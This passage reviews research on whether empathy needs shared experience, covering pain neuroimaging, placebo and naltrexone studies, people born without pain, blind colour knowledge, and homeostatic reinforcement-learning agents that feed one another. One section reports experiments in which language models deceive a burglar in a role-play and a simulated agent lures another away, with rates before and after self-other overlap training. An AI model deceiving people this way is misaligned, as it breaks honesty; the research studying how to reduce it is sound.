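A designer deciding whether a robot needs its own pain signal might ask whether people need to feel pain to understand it in others. *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals* lists three possibilities for how people understand language about the senses, and they apply to empathy too. Simulating an experience might be necessary for understanding it, might help without being necessary, or might do nothing useful. If simulation is necessary, someone who has never felt pain should be unable to judge it in others. If it only helps, that person should be able to judge it, but less well, and changing an ordinary person's own pain should change how they judge other people's. If it does nothing useful, neither never having felt pain nor a change in one's own pain should affect these judgements.

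### Felt and observed pain in the brain

Much of the research follows from an experiment by the neuroscientist Tania Singer and her colleagues, *Empathy for pain involves the affective but not sensory components of pain* (2004). They recruited 16 couples and scanned the women, according to Innovations Report's *Feeling empathy for a loved-one*. The scans used functional MRI, which measures changes in blood flow as an indirect sign of brain activity. Each woman sometimes received a painful stimulus and sometimes saw a signal that her partner, in the same room, was receiving one.

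Both events raised activity in the anterior insula, a region deep in the side of the brain, and in part of the anterior cingulate cortex, near the midline. Women with higher empathy scores showed more activity in these two regions. The posterior insula and the sensorimotor cortex responded only to the woman's own pain. Singer and her colleagues concluded that people who empathise with someone in pain share its unpleasantness but not its sensory qualities, such as its location.

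This conclusion depends on what the overlapping activity represents. *Somatic and vicarious pain are represented by dissociable multivariate brain patterns* (Krishnan, Woo and colleagues, 2016) cites an analysis of over 3,500 imaging studies in which the anterior insula and the dorsal anterior cingulate were among the regions most often active, whatever the task. Activity in such a region is weak evidence of pain. Suppose the region is active 90% of the time when people are in pain and 60% of the time when something merely grabs their attention. If the two are equally likely beforehand, seeing the region active raises the probability of pain only from 0.5 to 0.6.

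The measurements are also coarse. A scanner divides the brain into small blocks called voxels, each containing thousands of neurons, so two separate groups of neurons can produce activity in the same voxel. Averaging over a region hides further differences. For example, a region of four voxels might have activity levels of 3, 1, 3 and 1 during felt pain, and 1, 3, 1 and 3 during observed pain. The average is 2 in both cases, so the region looks equally involved. A pattern analysis instead multiplies each voxel's activity by a weight and adds up the results. With weights of 1, −1, 1 and −1, felt pain scores 4 and observed pain scores −4.

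Krishnan and colleagues used this kind of analysis. In their main study, 28 people felt heat of 46, 47 or 48°C on the forearm or foot. In another session, they looked at pictures of injured hands and feet, imagined the injuries happening to them, and rated how much pain they would feel. The researchers already had a brain pattern that had tracked felt pain in earlier studies. They built a second pattern to track the picture ratings, and always tested it on people whose data they hadn't used to build it. The table shows how often each pattern correctly distinguished the most painful condition from the least painful, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

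| Brain pattern | Felt pain | Observed pain |
|---|---|---|
| Built for felt pain | 100% | 32% |
| Built for observed pain | 64% | 100% |

Neither pattern did reliably better than chance on the other kind of pain. The pattern for observed pain drew mostly on regions that people use to think about other people's thoughts, such as the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex and the temporoparietal junction. Even in the insula and cingulate, where ordinary analysis showed the usual overlap, the weights of the two patterns were negatively correlated (−0.31 and −0.41).

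The brain also represented the hurt body part differently for felt and observed pain. Krishnan and colleagues could tell hand or arm from foot with 93% accuracy for both kinds of pain, but only felt pain showed the expected map in the somatosensory cortex. In a further study, 15 people received shocks and watched others in pain without being told to imagine themselves hurt. It found a similar separation between felt and observed pain, although the pattern for observed pain performed less well.

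These results are strong evidence against the idea that seeing an injury replays the observer's own pain. Participants were told to imagine the injury in their own bodies, which should have made a replay more likely. However, Krishnan and colleagues acknowledge that their method isn't the most sensitive way to find what the two kinds of pain share, because they trained each pattern on only one kind. Training a single pattern on both would suit that purpose better. The pictures also showed strangers' hands and feet, whereas Singer's participants knew that a loved one was being hurt nearby.

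Other pattern analyses have found brain responses common to different sights of pain. *Empathic pain evoked by sensory and emotional-communicative cues share common and process-specific neural representations* describes patterns of brain activity, consistently involving the middle of the insula, that occur when people see injuries or pained faces but not other upsetting scenes. The brain may well have a response specific to other people's pain, but this isn't yet evidence that observers feel pain themselves.

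### Changing a person's own pain

A better test is to change what people feel and see whether their empathy changes too. Rütgen, Seidel and colleagues (2015), in *Placebo analgesia and its opioidergic regulation*, did this with a fake painkiller. A doctor gave half the participants an inert pill and described it as an expensive, highly effective drug. The experimenters then secretly turned down the next few electric shocks so the pill seemed to work. They excluded ten people on whom the pill had no clear effect and eight because of technical problems, which left 49 people in the placebo group and 53 in a control group.

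In the scanner, participants sometimes received a shock to the hand and sometimes saw a photograph of another woman's face as she apparently received one. The woman was an actor and never got shocked. Participants knew she hadn't taken the pill, so they had no reason to think it had reduced her pain. Yet the placebo group rated her pain lower than the control group did and found it less unpleasant to watch. Activity in the insula and cingulate fell by similar amounts for their own pain and for hers.

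Placebo painkillers work partly through the body's own opioids, and the drug naltrexone blocks opioid receptors. In a second experiment with 50 people, everybody took the fake painkiller, and half also took naltrexone. Naltrexone cancelled the placebo's effect on both people's own pain and their ratings of the other person's pain. Participants didn't know whether they had taken naltrexone, so it is less likely that they were just giving the answers they thought the experimenters wanted.

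The experiments are good evidence that people's own pain affects their estimates of other people's, but the effect doesn't have to involve sharing. Participants may have judged how bad the shocks were from how much their own hands hurt. If they forgot to correct for the pill, they would have inferred that the shocks were mild and been less upset to see another person get one. Rütgen and colleagues note that naltrexone may have affected empathy only indirectly, through people's own pain.

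The same laboratory later tested naltrexone without a fake painkiller. In *Shared effects of the opioid antagonist naltrexone on first-hand and empathic pain*, Braunstein, Rütgen and Lamm (2026) gave 35 people naltrexone in one session and an inert pill in another, and told them that both pills improved the scanner images. The researchers expected naltrexone to increase pain, but participants rated their own shocks as less painful. The table gives the effects from all three experiments in standard deviations (Cohen's *d*), where negative values mean lower ratings. The 2026 experiment compared people with themselves, so its figures aren't strictly comparable with the others.

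| Rating | Fake painkiller (Rütgen and colleagues) | Naltrexone added to it (Rütgen and colleagues) | Naltrexone alone (Braunstein and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own pain | −0.79 | +0.62 | −0.43 |
| The other person's pain | −0.52 | +0.70 | −0.21 (not significant) |
| Own unpleasantness at the other's pain | −0.44 | +0.63 | −0.36 |

Participants' own pain and the unpleasantness they felt when watching another person's pain changed in the same direction, which gives some support to a link between the two, although nobody had predicted that direction. But their estimates of the other person's pain didn't reliably change. The study was also small for effects of this size, naltrexone made no difference when participants put a hand in cold water, and a technical fault ruined the brain scans.

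Braunstein and colleagues say that their laboratory's placebo findings have not yet been independently replicated, although other researchers have reported something similar with the painkiller acetaminophen. In a separate study, *ERP Indicators of Self-Pain and Other Pain Reductions due to Placebo Analgesia*, a placebo lowered people's own pain and slightly lowered their discomfort at someone else's, but it didn't lower their ratings of the other person's pain. Hartmann, Riva and colleagues (2021), in *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others’ Pain*, used a placebo on one hand of 45 participants and found that it didn't specifically reduce their empathy for pain in the same hand of other people. It should have done so if people replay the sensation of an injury in the matching part of their own body. The clearest evidence for this kind of replay comes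 from Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Placebo Effect on Modulating Empathic Pain*, who found that a placebo reduced the response to others' pain in the posterior insula, one of the areas that had responded only to participants' own pain in Singer's experiment.

Drug studies also suggest that how much people share others' states can change while their judgement of those states stays the same. Braunstein and colleagues cite experiments in which psilocybin, MDMA and alcohol changed people's emotional responses to others but not how well they identified others' states. One study of LSD found that it changed both.

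Brain damage provides another kind of causal evidence. In *Anterior insular cortex is necessary for empathetic pain perception*, Gu, Gao and colleagues studied patients with damage to the anterior insula or the anterior cingulate, and concluded that people need the anterior insula to perceive others' pain normally. But the anterior insula has many functions, and the study doesn't show which of them matters here. Those with insula damage could have lost the ability to respond to others' pain as if it were their own, or just the ability to notice that something important was happening.

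### People who have never felt pain

A few people are born unable to feel pain, so they can't be replaying it when they see someone hurt. Nicolas Danziger and his colleagues compared such patients with other people in *Is pain the price of empathy?* (2006), using three kinds of evidence about someone else's pain:

- **Descriptions.** When they heard about imaginary painful situations, the patients rated them much as the control group did.
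- **Faces.** The patients were about as likely as the control group to infer pain from a facial expression.
- **Accidents.** When they watched videos of painful events in which nobody visibly or audibly reacted, the patients gave lower and more varied ratings, and they found the videos less upsetting.

The patients had presumably learned from other people which injuries hurt and what a person in pain looks like. This was enough when somebody described the injury or showed pain, but it worked less well when the patients had to judge how much an event would hurt just by watching it. In the kitchen, they should have little trouble recognising the pain of a person who yelps at a hot mug, but they might underestimate the burn of someone who keeps quiet.

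Patients with more emotional empathy gave higher ratings to other people's pain, but the control group showed no such relationship. Caring about others may therefore have partly made up for the missing experience, perhaps because the patients who cared more had paid closer attention to what people said about pain.

Danziger and two colleagues scanned patients in a later study. They expected weaker activity than usual in the insula and cingulate, according to a passage quoted in ShockMD's *The Neurobiology of Empathy through Pain Research* (2009). But the review *Walking a fine line* reports that the sight of pain activated both regions in patients and control participants alike. In the patients only, activity in midline regions involved in taking another person's perspective rose with their empathy scores. According to the British Psychological Society's summary, Danziger's interpretation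 was that the patients relied on emotional perspective-taking because they couldn't simulate the sensation.

This counts against taking activity in the insula and cingulate as a sign of shared pain, because here it occurred in people with no pain to share. The patients may still have shared something more general by reusing their own experience of fear, grief and other distress, which they had presumably felt. *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* adds that the patients' brains may have developed unusually, so they may not understand pain as other people do. In that study, hypnosis reduced ordinary people's own pain, and their brains then responded less to pain in others.

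Some gaps in experience may be harder to make up for. Rütgen and colleagues mention patients who couldn't feel one kind of pleasant touch and couldn't judge it accurately in other people either. People often talk about pain and show it on their faces, but they rarely describe how pleasant a light stroke on the arm is, so these patients may have had much less to learn from.

Ordinary people also lack experience of some kinds of pain. In Science News' *I feel your pain, even though I can't feel mine*, the pain researcher Marco Loggia asks how a man can understand menstrual pain, or how anyone can empathise with a dog that has hurt its tail. He suggests that people in these cases may use the same brain regions as Danziger's patients.

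### People who have never seen colour

People born blind are somewhat like Frank Jackson's Mary, the scientist in the black-and-white room, except that they have seen no shades of grey either. *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts, reports that many of them still know that red is closer to orange than to green, and that people arrange colours in a circle. They can also reason about what gives things their colours. They must have learned all this from language, because colours can't be touched, heard or smelled.

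Blind people's knowledge of particular objects is less complete. In *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, all but a few blind participants correctly named the colours of fruits and vegetables, but they didn't use colour when they sorted the same foods into groups. Knowing the colours seems to have played little part in how they thought about food.

The same paper describes a study in which blind and sighted people agreed that elephants and rhinos are bigger than cows and bears, but only the sighted participants judged bears to be bigger than cows. People probably mention the size of elephants far more often than they compare bears with cows. *Adjectives improve color perception in visually impaired people through multisensory stimulation* reports a similar pattern for colour. Blind and sighted people agree more about natural things, such as bananas, and objects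 whose colour has a purpose, such as stop signs, than about objects whose colour has no function.

These findings show that people can learn much of the structure of an experience through language, including the similarity relations from the argument about inverted colours. But the findings concern general knowledge, not the state of a particular person. A blind person who knows that bananas are yellow can't infer from this whether the friend beside them has noticed the banana on the table. They would need to know where the friend is looking and what is in the way. They could reason about this from what they have learned about eyes and lines of sight, but the colour experiments didn't test that reasoning.

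### When people can share but don't

The patients who could not feel pain could often judge other people's pain without re-creating it in themselves. Research on psychopathy, a personality disorder whose features include callousness and a lack of remorse, suggests that some people can share another person's response but usually don't.

*Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* describes a study in which Meffert and colleagues (2013) scanned adults with psychopathy and a control group. Participants first just watched clips of a hand being hurt. They were then told to imagine what the person in the clip was feeling as they watched, and finally they experienced the events themselves. When participants just watched, their brain activity overlapped less with the response to their own pain in the psychopathy group than in the control group. This difference largely disappeared when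 they tried to imagine the other person's feelings.

As with other findings of overlap, the extra activity in the insula might mean that the participants were sharing pain, or only that they were now paying attention. But the instruction clearly had some effect, and the result fits with research cited in *Rational, emotional, or both?*, in which people with psychopathy could take another person's perspective deliberately but were poor at doing so automatically.

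Many earlier studies showed upsetting pictures to people with psychopathy, found a weak response, and tested no further. *Capacity for upregulation of emotional processing in psychopathy* argues that this method can't distinguish people who are unable to respond from people who don't bother to. A test of empathy should therefore measure responses both with and without a request to respond. A person or machine that responds only when asked has the ability but doesn't normally use it, and so may fail to respond to an injured person who can't ask.

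The Vienna laboratory that ran the placebo experiments found some evidence that sharing another person's state makes people help. Braunstein and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment, also led by Hartmann, in which people who had taken a fake painkiller sacrificed less to reduce someone else's pain. This could be because they shared less of the pain or because they thought there was less of it to relieve.

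### Whether people understand those like themselves better

Bennett and Maruyama require an empathetic agent to have compulsions and experiences similar to those of the people it tries to understand. If human empathy works this way too, people should understand those like themselves better. Communication between autistic and non-autistic people is one possible test, because the two groups often differ in how they experience sounds, touch and social situations. The autistic scholar Damian Milton called their difficulties a "double empathy problem", arguing that each group misunderstands the other and that the problem doesn't come only from a deficit in autistic people.

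An early experiment, described in *Investigating Markers of Rapport in Autistic and Nonautistic Interactions*, seemed to support him. In it, 72 adults passed information along chains, as in the game of telephone, with 24 people in autistic chains, 24 in non-autistic chains, and 24 in mixed chains with equal numbers of both. The autistic chains preserved as much information as the non-autistic ones, but the mixed chains lost more. However, each condition had only three chains of eight people, and one forgetful person near the start of a chain can reduce the information that reaches everyone after them.

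Crompton, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people*, repeated the test with a much larger sample of 311 people. Autistic chains again did as well as non-autistic ones, but this time mixed chains did too. *Visuospatial information transfer and task self-assessment within and between autistic and non-autistic adults* also found no difference between autistic and non-autistic chains when the information was visual and spatial instead of verbal.

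So there is now stronger evidence that autistic people aren't generally worse at communicating, but weaker evidence that similarity helps. Both results provide little direct evidence about empathy, because a participant can repeat a story accurately without knowing whether the person telling it is bored, anxious or in pain. People with the same diagnosis can also differ greatly in what they find painful or pleasant, so sorting them by diagnosis only roughly matches them by experience.

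*How Do We Empathize with Someone Who Is Not Like Us?*, by Lamm, Meltzoff and Decety, tested the condition more directly by asking participants to empathise with patients who felt no pain from surgical procedures but did feel pain from a soft touch. A participant who relied only on their own responses would get both cases wrong. Empathising with the patients' pain at a soft touch still activated the insula and cingulate, even though it wouldn't have hurt the participants. People can apparently use what they know about another person to produce a fitting emotional response. If so, similarity helps empathy but isn't required for it, at least when somebody tells the observer what the difference is.

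### How accurate ordinary people are

All this concerns how people estimate others' states, but their estimates might not be very good. In the early 1990s, the psychologist William Ickes and his colleagues developed a way to measure empathic accuracy in ordinary conversation. It has four steps:

1. The researchers film two people talking.
2. One of them, the target, watches the recording and reports what they were thinking or feeling at particular moments.
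3. The other, the perceiver, watches the same moments and writes down what they believe the target was thinking or feeling.
4. Independent judges compare the two accounts. They give 2 points if the content is essentially the same, 1 if it is similar and 0 if it is different.

In *Empathic Accuracy and Observed Demand Behavior in Couples*, men who inferred their partners' thoughts earned about 20% of the possible points on average. With ten thoughts to infer, that would be 4 points out of 20, which a man could earn by getting two exactly right and missing the other eight, or by coming close on four and missing the rest.

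This is a low score for people who live together, but the test is hard. *It Is Hard to Read Minds without Words* explains that perceivers have to follow how someone's thoughts and feelings change from moment to moment, whereas in many other tests they only have to name the emotion in a photograph. A man might see that his partner is annoyed and still score nothing, because he thinks she is annoyed about the dishes when she is thinking about his mother. The score also doesn't correct for lucky guesses. In an argument about money, "she thinks I spend too much" is a fairly safe guess even for someone who hasn't been listening.

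*Individual Differences and Similarities in the Judgement of Facial Pain* describes a study in which patients with coronary artery disease and nurses rated the patients' pain on the same scale. The nurses' ratings were accurate 60% of the time, too low 27.6% of the time and too high 12.4%. That accuracy is three times the figure for reading thoughts, but the two aren't directly comparable, because a number on a scale is much easier to match than a sentence. A nurse who gave every patient the most common rating would also be right fairly often.

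Health professionals do seem to err towards underestimating pain, however. The same paper cites a review of 13 studies which found that they were more likely to do this than patients' relatives. Relatives know how a particular patient behaves when well, and they may also worry more. A nurse has seen many people in severe pain and may judge each new patient against them.

*Inferential accuracy in classroom contexts* supports renaming the ability these tests measure "inferential accuracy", because "empathic" wrongly suggests that the ability always leads people to help.

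The tests treat the target's own account as the correct answer. *Exploring Actual and Presumed Links between Accurately Inferring Contents of Other People’s Minds and Prosocial Outcomes* argues that researchers have little choice, since thoughts and feelings are subjective. But a target who watches the recording afterwards may have forgotten what they were thinking. People may also use pain scales differently. If a patient rates their pain at 8 and the nurse rates it at 6, the nurse may have underestimated it, or may be someone who understood it well but reserves 8 for worse pain.

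## Experiments with artificial agents given feeling-like objectives

Most people who see someone in pain both know about the pain and share some of it, so it is hard to tell from experiments on people which of the two makes them help. Researchers can give artificial agents each ability separately. In the clearest experiments of this kind, researchers put two simulated agents in a small world with food, gave them something like hunger, and recorded whether one fed the other.

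### Reward as relief

These agents learn by reinforcement learning, a method that makes an agent more likely to repeat actions that earned it a reward. Designers usually attach the reward to events in the world, such as winning a game. In homeostatic reinforcement learning, which Keramati and Gutkin set out in 2011, the reward comes from the agent's own body. The agent has an internal quantity to regulate, such as its energy, and a set point where that quantity ought to be. Its homeostatic drive, *D*, grows as the quantity moves away from the set point, and its reward is the fall in drive from one step to the next:

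r_{t+1} = β(D_t − D_{t+1})

The constant β only sets the scale of the reward. Suppose the kitchen robot's drive is the squared difference between the temperature of its gripper and a set point of 30 degrees. At 40 degrees the drive is 100. If the gripper cools to 34 degrees, the drive falls to 16 and the robot receives a reward of 84β. It loses the same amount if the gripper heats up again, so it can't gain by repeatedly burning itself and cooling down. The robot receives no reward while its gripper stays at 30 degrees.

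### Two agents and one supply of food

In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025), Yoshida and Man used this kind of reward to find out when one agent would feed another. Their earlier paper, *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024), used the same three environments and gave agents direct access to each other's internal states. The 2025 paper added agents that had to infer those states from outward signs.

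The simplest environment copies an experiment by the primatologist Frans de Waal, who separated two capuchin monkeys with a mesh and found that a monkey with food would share it. In the simulation, one agent (the possessor) has the food and the other (the partner) can only wait. Each agent's energy is either High or Low. High energy drops to Low with probability 0.1 at each step and stays Low until the agent is fed. At every step the possessor either eats or passes food to the partner. The episode ends if either agent stays Low for ten steps in a row, or after 2,000 steps.

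Yoshida and Man compared four conditions, with 20 runs of each:

- **None.** The possessor's reward depends only on its own drive, and it can't observe the partner's energy.
- **Cognitive.** It can observe the partner's energy, but its reward still depends only on its own drive.
- **Affective.** It can't observe the partner's energy, but its drive includes the partner's: D = D_possessor + w · D_partner, with the weight *w* set at 0.5.
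- **Full.** It can observe the partner's energy, and its drive includes the partner's.

In the "none" and "cognitive" conditions, the possessor did not learn to help, and episodes stayed short. In the "affective" and "full" conditions, it learned to keep both agents fed, and episodes became long. The affective possessor passed food very often, whether or not the partner needed it. The full possessor was more selective, passing food when the partner was Low.

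The affective possessor therefore helped without being able to tell what state its partner was in, and it is doubtful that it shared that state. The partner's drive was part of the reward that shaped the possessor's network during training, but it wasn't an input to the network. After training, the partner's hunger could no longer change anything in the possessor, which gave food away only out of habit.

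### One step worked by hand

The drive in this environment is −ln P*, where P* is how desirable a state is. Yoshida and Man set P* to 0.95 for High and 0.05 for Low, so the drive is 0.051 for a High agent and 2.996 for a Low one. When a step starts with the possessor High and the partner Low, the possessor can eat the food or pass it. If it eats, it stays High and the partner stays Low. If it passes the food, the partner becomes High, but the possessor has a 10% chance of becoming Low, so its expected drive is 0.9 × 0.051 + 0.1 × 2.996, or 0.346.

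| Expected drive after the step | Eat | Pass |
|---|---|---|
| Possessor's own | 0.051 | 0.346 |
| Partner's | 2.996 | 0.051 |
| Total with no coupling (w = 0) | 0.051 | 0.346 |
| Total with w = 0.5 | 1.549 | 0.371 |

Lower is better, so the possessor should eat if its drive excludes the partner's and pass if *w* is 0.5. The best action changes when *w* is about 0.1. This threshold equals the possessor's chance of going hungry if it passes, because passing relieves the partner's hunger with certainty but carries a 10% risk of hunger for the possessor. If both agents are Low, the possessor should feed itself first at any weight below 1. These calculations use the published parameters and look only one step ahead. Yoshida and Man do not report these results.

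Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, found a threshold of about 0.91 in a similar one-step world. These thresholds depend on how each simulation sets the costs, so neither figure shows how much weight a household robot should give to people's hunger. In a longer task, Sanyal also disabled parts of agents that already helped. Cutting the coupling stopped the helping, as did shuffling the partner's signal. The effect of shuffling suggests that the signal has to track the actual partner, and that extra distress alone isn't enough. Coupling didn't guarantee a rescue when the agents used up energy faster. Sanyal states that none of this is a claim about empathy.

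The main finding of both studies follows almost directly from the reward. An agent whose reward depends only on its own drive will not risk hunger for no return. The weight *w* plays the same role as λ in Albarracin and colleagues' simulations, and researchers chose the values of both.

Yoshida and Man's reward rule also removes a selfish motive for feeding the partner. The episode ends when the partner starves, but a possessor that keeps its energy High earns nothing from further steps, so it loses nothing when they stop. If each step of survival earned a reward, a selfish possessor that could see its partner starving might well learn to help.

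The coupling term could also mean either that the possessor shares the partner's hunger or that it simply has the partner's welfare as a second goal. Letting the possessor look away, and so drop the partner's drive from the sum, would help to tell these apart, but the possessor had no such option in the published experiments.

### Moving agents

In the second environment, the agents occupy a row of five positions. The partner is stuck at the left end and the food is at the right end, so the possessor has to fetch food, carry it to the partner and hand it over. Energy is now a continuous number with a set point of 0. It falls by 0.003 per step and rises by 0.1 with each meal. The drive is the square of the energy level, so a surplus is as bad as an equal deficit, and the episode ends if either agent's energy leaves the range from −1 to 1.

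In the third environment, both agents move around an open field and either can feed the other. An agent whose energy falls below −0.7 can't move until its partner feeds it. At every step, each agent also has a small chance of an accident that cuts its energy to −0.7 and immobilises it.

Again, agents helped only when their own drive included their partner's. In one recorded sequence from the field, an agent fetched food for a partner that couldn't move and got it moving again.

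### Learning to read a partner's expression

In all these experiments, the simulator gave the agents one another's true energy levels. Yoshida and Man then removed this access in the first two environments and replaced it with something like a facial expression. A small neural network with random, fixed weights turns each agent's energy into five numbers that both agents can see. The possessor learns to interpret them in four steps:

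1. It senses its own energy and observes its own expression.
2. A second network, the self-decoder, guesses the energy from the expression. Training reduces the squared error of its guesses.
3. The possessor feeds the partner's expression into the same decoder, which gives an estimate of the partner's energy.
4. The square of this estimate serves as the partner's drive, and the possessor adds half of it to its own.

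If the partner's energy is −0.5 but the decoder estimates −0.4, the possessor will calculate the partner's drive as 0.16 instead of 0.25 and will undervalue helping.

This implements the simulation account of mind-reading. It also solves the problem Bennett and Maruyama left open of how an agent could match what it feels with what it observes in others. The decoder learns entirely from the possessor's own states, so nobody has to label the partner's. But unlike people, the possessor always has the equivalent of a mirror in front of its face.

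The table shows the average episode length, in steps, in the five-position world, with 95% confidence intervals. In the cognitive and full conditions, the possessor's policy received either the partner's raw expression or the decoder's estimate.

| Condition | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive, raw expression | 356 ± 29 | 368 ± 31 |
| Cognitive, decoded energy | 342 ± 36 | 295 ± 26 |
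| Affective | 2,147 ± 558 | 1,628 ± 795 |
| Full, raw expression | 2,625 ± 499 | 1,125 ± 802 |
| Full, decoded energy | 2,812 ± 368 | 1,182 ± 791 |

A partner that starts at the set point and never eats loses 0.003 per step, so it lasts about 333 steps. The cognitive possessors therefore did roughly as well as if they had never fed their partners, even with a trained decoder estimating the partner's hunger. Training the decoder more than doubled survival in the full condition, but its benefit is less certain in the affective condition, where the two confidence intervals overlap.

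Even an untrained decoder, whose estimates are random, let partners live several times longer than in the cognitive condition. Yoshida and Man suspect that this is related to energy being continuous, and they call for more experiments. One possible explanation is that a small network of this type, if its built-in constants are close to zero, gives an output near zero when energy is zero and larger outputs as energy moves away from zero in either direction. Squaring that output would produce a drive of roughly the right shape, though on the wrong scale. If so, the agents succeeded partly because the set point was zero. Moving the set point to 0.5 would test this.

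### What varying the similarity would test

The decoder works in unusually favourable conditions. Each agent's state is a single number, both agents turn that number into an expression in the same fixed way, and neither can hide or exaggerate its hunger. A person can be hungry, tired and embarrassed at once, and may hide the hunger by smiling and refusing more food. No human took part in any of these simulations, so they do not directly test whether a machine could read a person this way.

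These experiments offer a good way to test Bennett and Maruyama's two conditions for empathy, which are similar compulsions and comparable experiences. Both conditions hold almost perfectly in them, and an experimenter could weaken one at a time.

The experimenter could vary the compulsions by giving the partner a set point of 0.5 and leaving the possessor's at 0. When the partner's energy was 0, the possessor would estimate it correctly but conclude that the partner was content when it was hungry. The experimenter could vary the experiences by training the decoder only while the possessor was well fed, then showing it a starving partner. This would roughly resemble the situation of the people born unable to feel pain, who judged other people's pain less well when nobody visibly reacted.

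A third change would alter the partner's expressions by making its encoder gradually less like the possessor's. The experimenter would need to measure the decoder's errors as well as the partner's survival. Suppose the partner's expressions were reversed, so that it looked overfed when it was hungry. The decoder would estimate an energy of −0.5 as 0.5, but both values give a drive of 0.25, and a meal would reduce both the real and the estimated drive. The coupled reward would therefore still favour feeding the partner, even though the possessor estimated the partner's energy with the wrong sign.

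### Imagining oneself in another's place

An older design uses the agent's own experience without any expressions. Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, built an agent that estimates how well off another agent is by imagining that the two have changed places. It is an extension of Q-learning, a method in which an agent learns to predict the total future reward it can expect from each action in each situation. The agent first learns these values for itself. It then constructs a picture of the world with its own position and the other's swapped, looks up how good that situation would be for itself, and takes this as the other's value. A selfishness weight, *k*, combines the two:

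value = k · (own value) + (1 − k) · (value of the other's place)

In one test, a robot shares a room with a cat that wanders at random. The robot earns a reward of 1 for each step it remains in working order. When they collide, whichever is above or to the right harms the other, and a harmed cat leaves the room. Purely selfish robots harmed the cat more often and survived more easily, because the cat was the only danger in the room. Less selfish robots learned more slowly but eventually survived without harming the cat.

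In the other test, a robot and a simulated human collect nine batteries. The first battery each of them takes is worth 1.0, the second 0.9, and so on. A robot that took all nine would earn 5.4, while a split of five and four would earn the two a combined 7.4. The division was most equal when *k* was 0.5. At 0.25, the robot took fewer batteries than the human. Bussmann and colleagues ran each version only five times.

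The robot's estimate depends entirely on where the cat is. It simulates what the cat wants without any evidence from the cat's behaviour, so nothing the cat does could show the robot that it had misjudged. Bussmann and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty, noting that a robot may find it rewarding to plug itself into a wall, whereas a cat won't. They suggest that designers project only some rewards onto others, such as those for avoiding physical harm, and let the other agent signal when the robot gets it wrong. They also hand-coded the place-swapping, which worked even when the cat was out of the robot's sight.

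*EMOTE* (2023) describes a later system that transforms another agent's situation into an "empathetic state", a version that the learner can judge by its own standards. In a world where each agent collects its own kind of pellet, the system treated the other agent's pellets as equivalent to the learner's. However, in one environment, where a button stood in front of a door that the other agent was heading for, the system sometimes wrongly treated the button as a pellet. This happened because the other agent moved towards the door much as the learner moved towards its own pellets.

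### Shared representations of self and other

Some researchers have tried to make a network represent itself and others more similarly, without giving it anything like hunger or pain. In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) hoped this would make AI systems more honest. They cite studies in which unusually altruistic people showed more overlap between their brain responses to their own distress and to other people's.

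The researchers' main test gives a language model an imagined scenario in which it is in a house with a burglar called Bob. Both want to steal an expensive object, but only the model knows which room it is in. If Bob asks and the model names the room with the cheap object, the researchers count the answer as deceptive. To train the model, they gave it pairs of sentences that differed only in who wanted the object and who was to receive the recommendation. They measured how much the model's internal activity at one layer differed between the two sentences, and adjusted the model to reduce that difference.

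| Model | Deceptive before | Deceptive when asked to be honest | Deceptive after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 73.6% | 73.2% | 17.3% |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 100% | 100% | 9.4% |
| CalmeRys, 78 billion | 100% | 100% | 2.7% |

The two larger models also became almost entirely honest in two new scenarios, a treasure hunt and an escape room. The smallest model still deceived Bob in 99.7% of treasure hunts and 59.2% of escape rooms.

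The improvement is large, but it may have little to do with empathy. A model recommending a room to itself will name the one with the expensive object. If training makes it process Bob's case in the same way, it will name that room to Bob too, without needing to represent what Bob sees or wants. A scenario in which the honest answer to Bob differed from the model's recommendation to itself would help to separate honesty from this habit. The evidence that greater overlap caused the change is also weaker for Gemma. Its overlap did not change on the measure that the researchers used for the other two models, and they found an increase only in a different set of layers.

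The same doubt applies to a second experiment, with simulated agents that move around. A blue agent knows which of two landmarks is the goal. A red agent doesn't know and follows the blue one, which earns a reward for luring it to the wrong landmark. Overlap training reduced the difference between the blue agent's internal activity when the red agent was in view and when it wasn't. Afterwards the blue agent behaved much like one that had never had a reason to deceive. But an agent that ignored the red agent would also head straight for the goal, so the training may have made the blue agent less deceptive by making it less responsive to other agents.

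Carauleanu and colleagues recognise that too much overlap could destroy useful distinctions between self and other. They tested for this by asking the language models where Bob believed an object was when he and the model had seen it in different places. After training, two models were still right every time and the third 95.2% of the time. So the models could still tell their own perspective from Bob's, at least in a simple case. *Artificial Empathy* (2026) criticises the method for being driven mainly by intuition and for requiring researchers to find the right representations of self and other inside the network.

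In the master's dissertation *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment*, Wyrick (2025) looked for shared representations that a network had not been deliberately trained to form. The network learned a game in which two characters, Frog and Toad, cross rough ground together. A character that runs out of energy is in distress and can't move, which holds up both. Either character can give up one unit of energy so that the other gains two. The network always played Frog and learned from about six million game states that a separate program had labelled with a good action.

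In the network that Wyrick examined most closely, 4 of the 17 units in the first layer were more active when either character was in distress. One of them had an average activity of 0.003 when neither was in distress, 0.054 for Frog, 0.039 for Toad and 0.129 for both. These units are close to what Bennett and Maruyama call mirror symbols. Wyrick then traced where their signals went, and found three main pathways:

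- The four mirror-like units fed a second-layer unit that made Frog leap forward, which protects Frog from rough ground.
- Units that responded differently to Frog and Toad fed another that made Frog help.
- A third second-layer unit received both kinds of signal and also made Frog help.

Wyrick calls the third pathway a functional analogue of affective empathy, but its strongest input came from a unit that responded mainly to Toad's distress. When mirror-like signals acted without such a unit, Frog protected itself, much as personal distress in people can lead to withdrawal. Helping in this network therefore depended heavily on information about whose distress it was.

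The mirror-like units may also have a simpler explanation. The game used the number 9 to mark a character in distress, whichever character it was, so a unit that responded to 9s would look like a mirror neuron. The overall measure of mirroring peaked early in training and fell as the network got better at the game, so skilled play didn't seem to require much mirroring. Distress was only a code in the network's input. The network was trained to copy labelled actions, and it had no objective that would make low energy bad for it.

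### Whether vulnerability is enough

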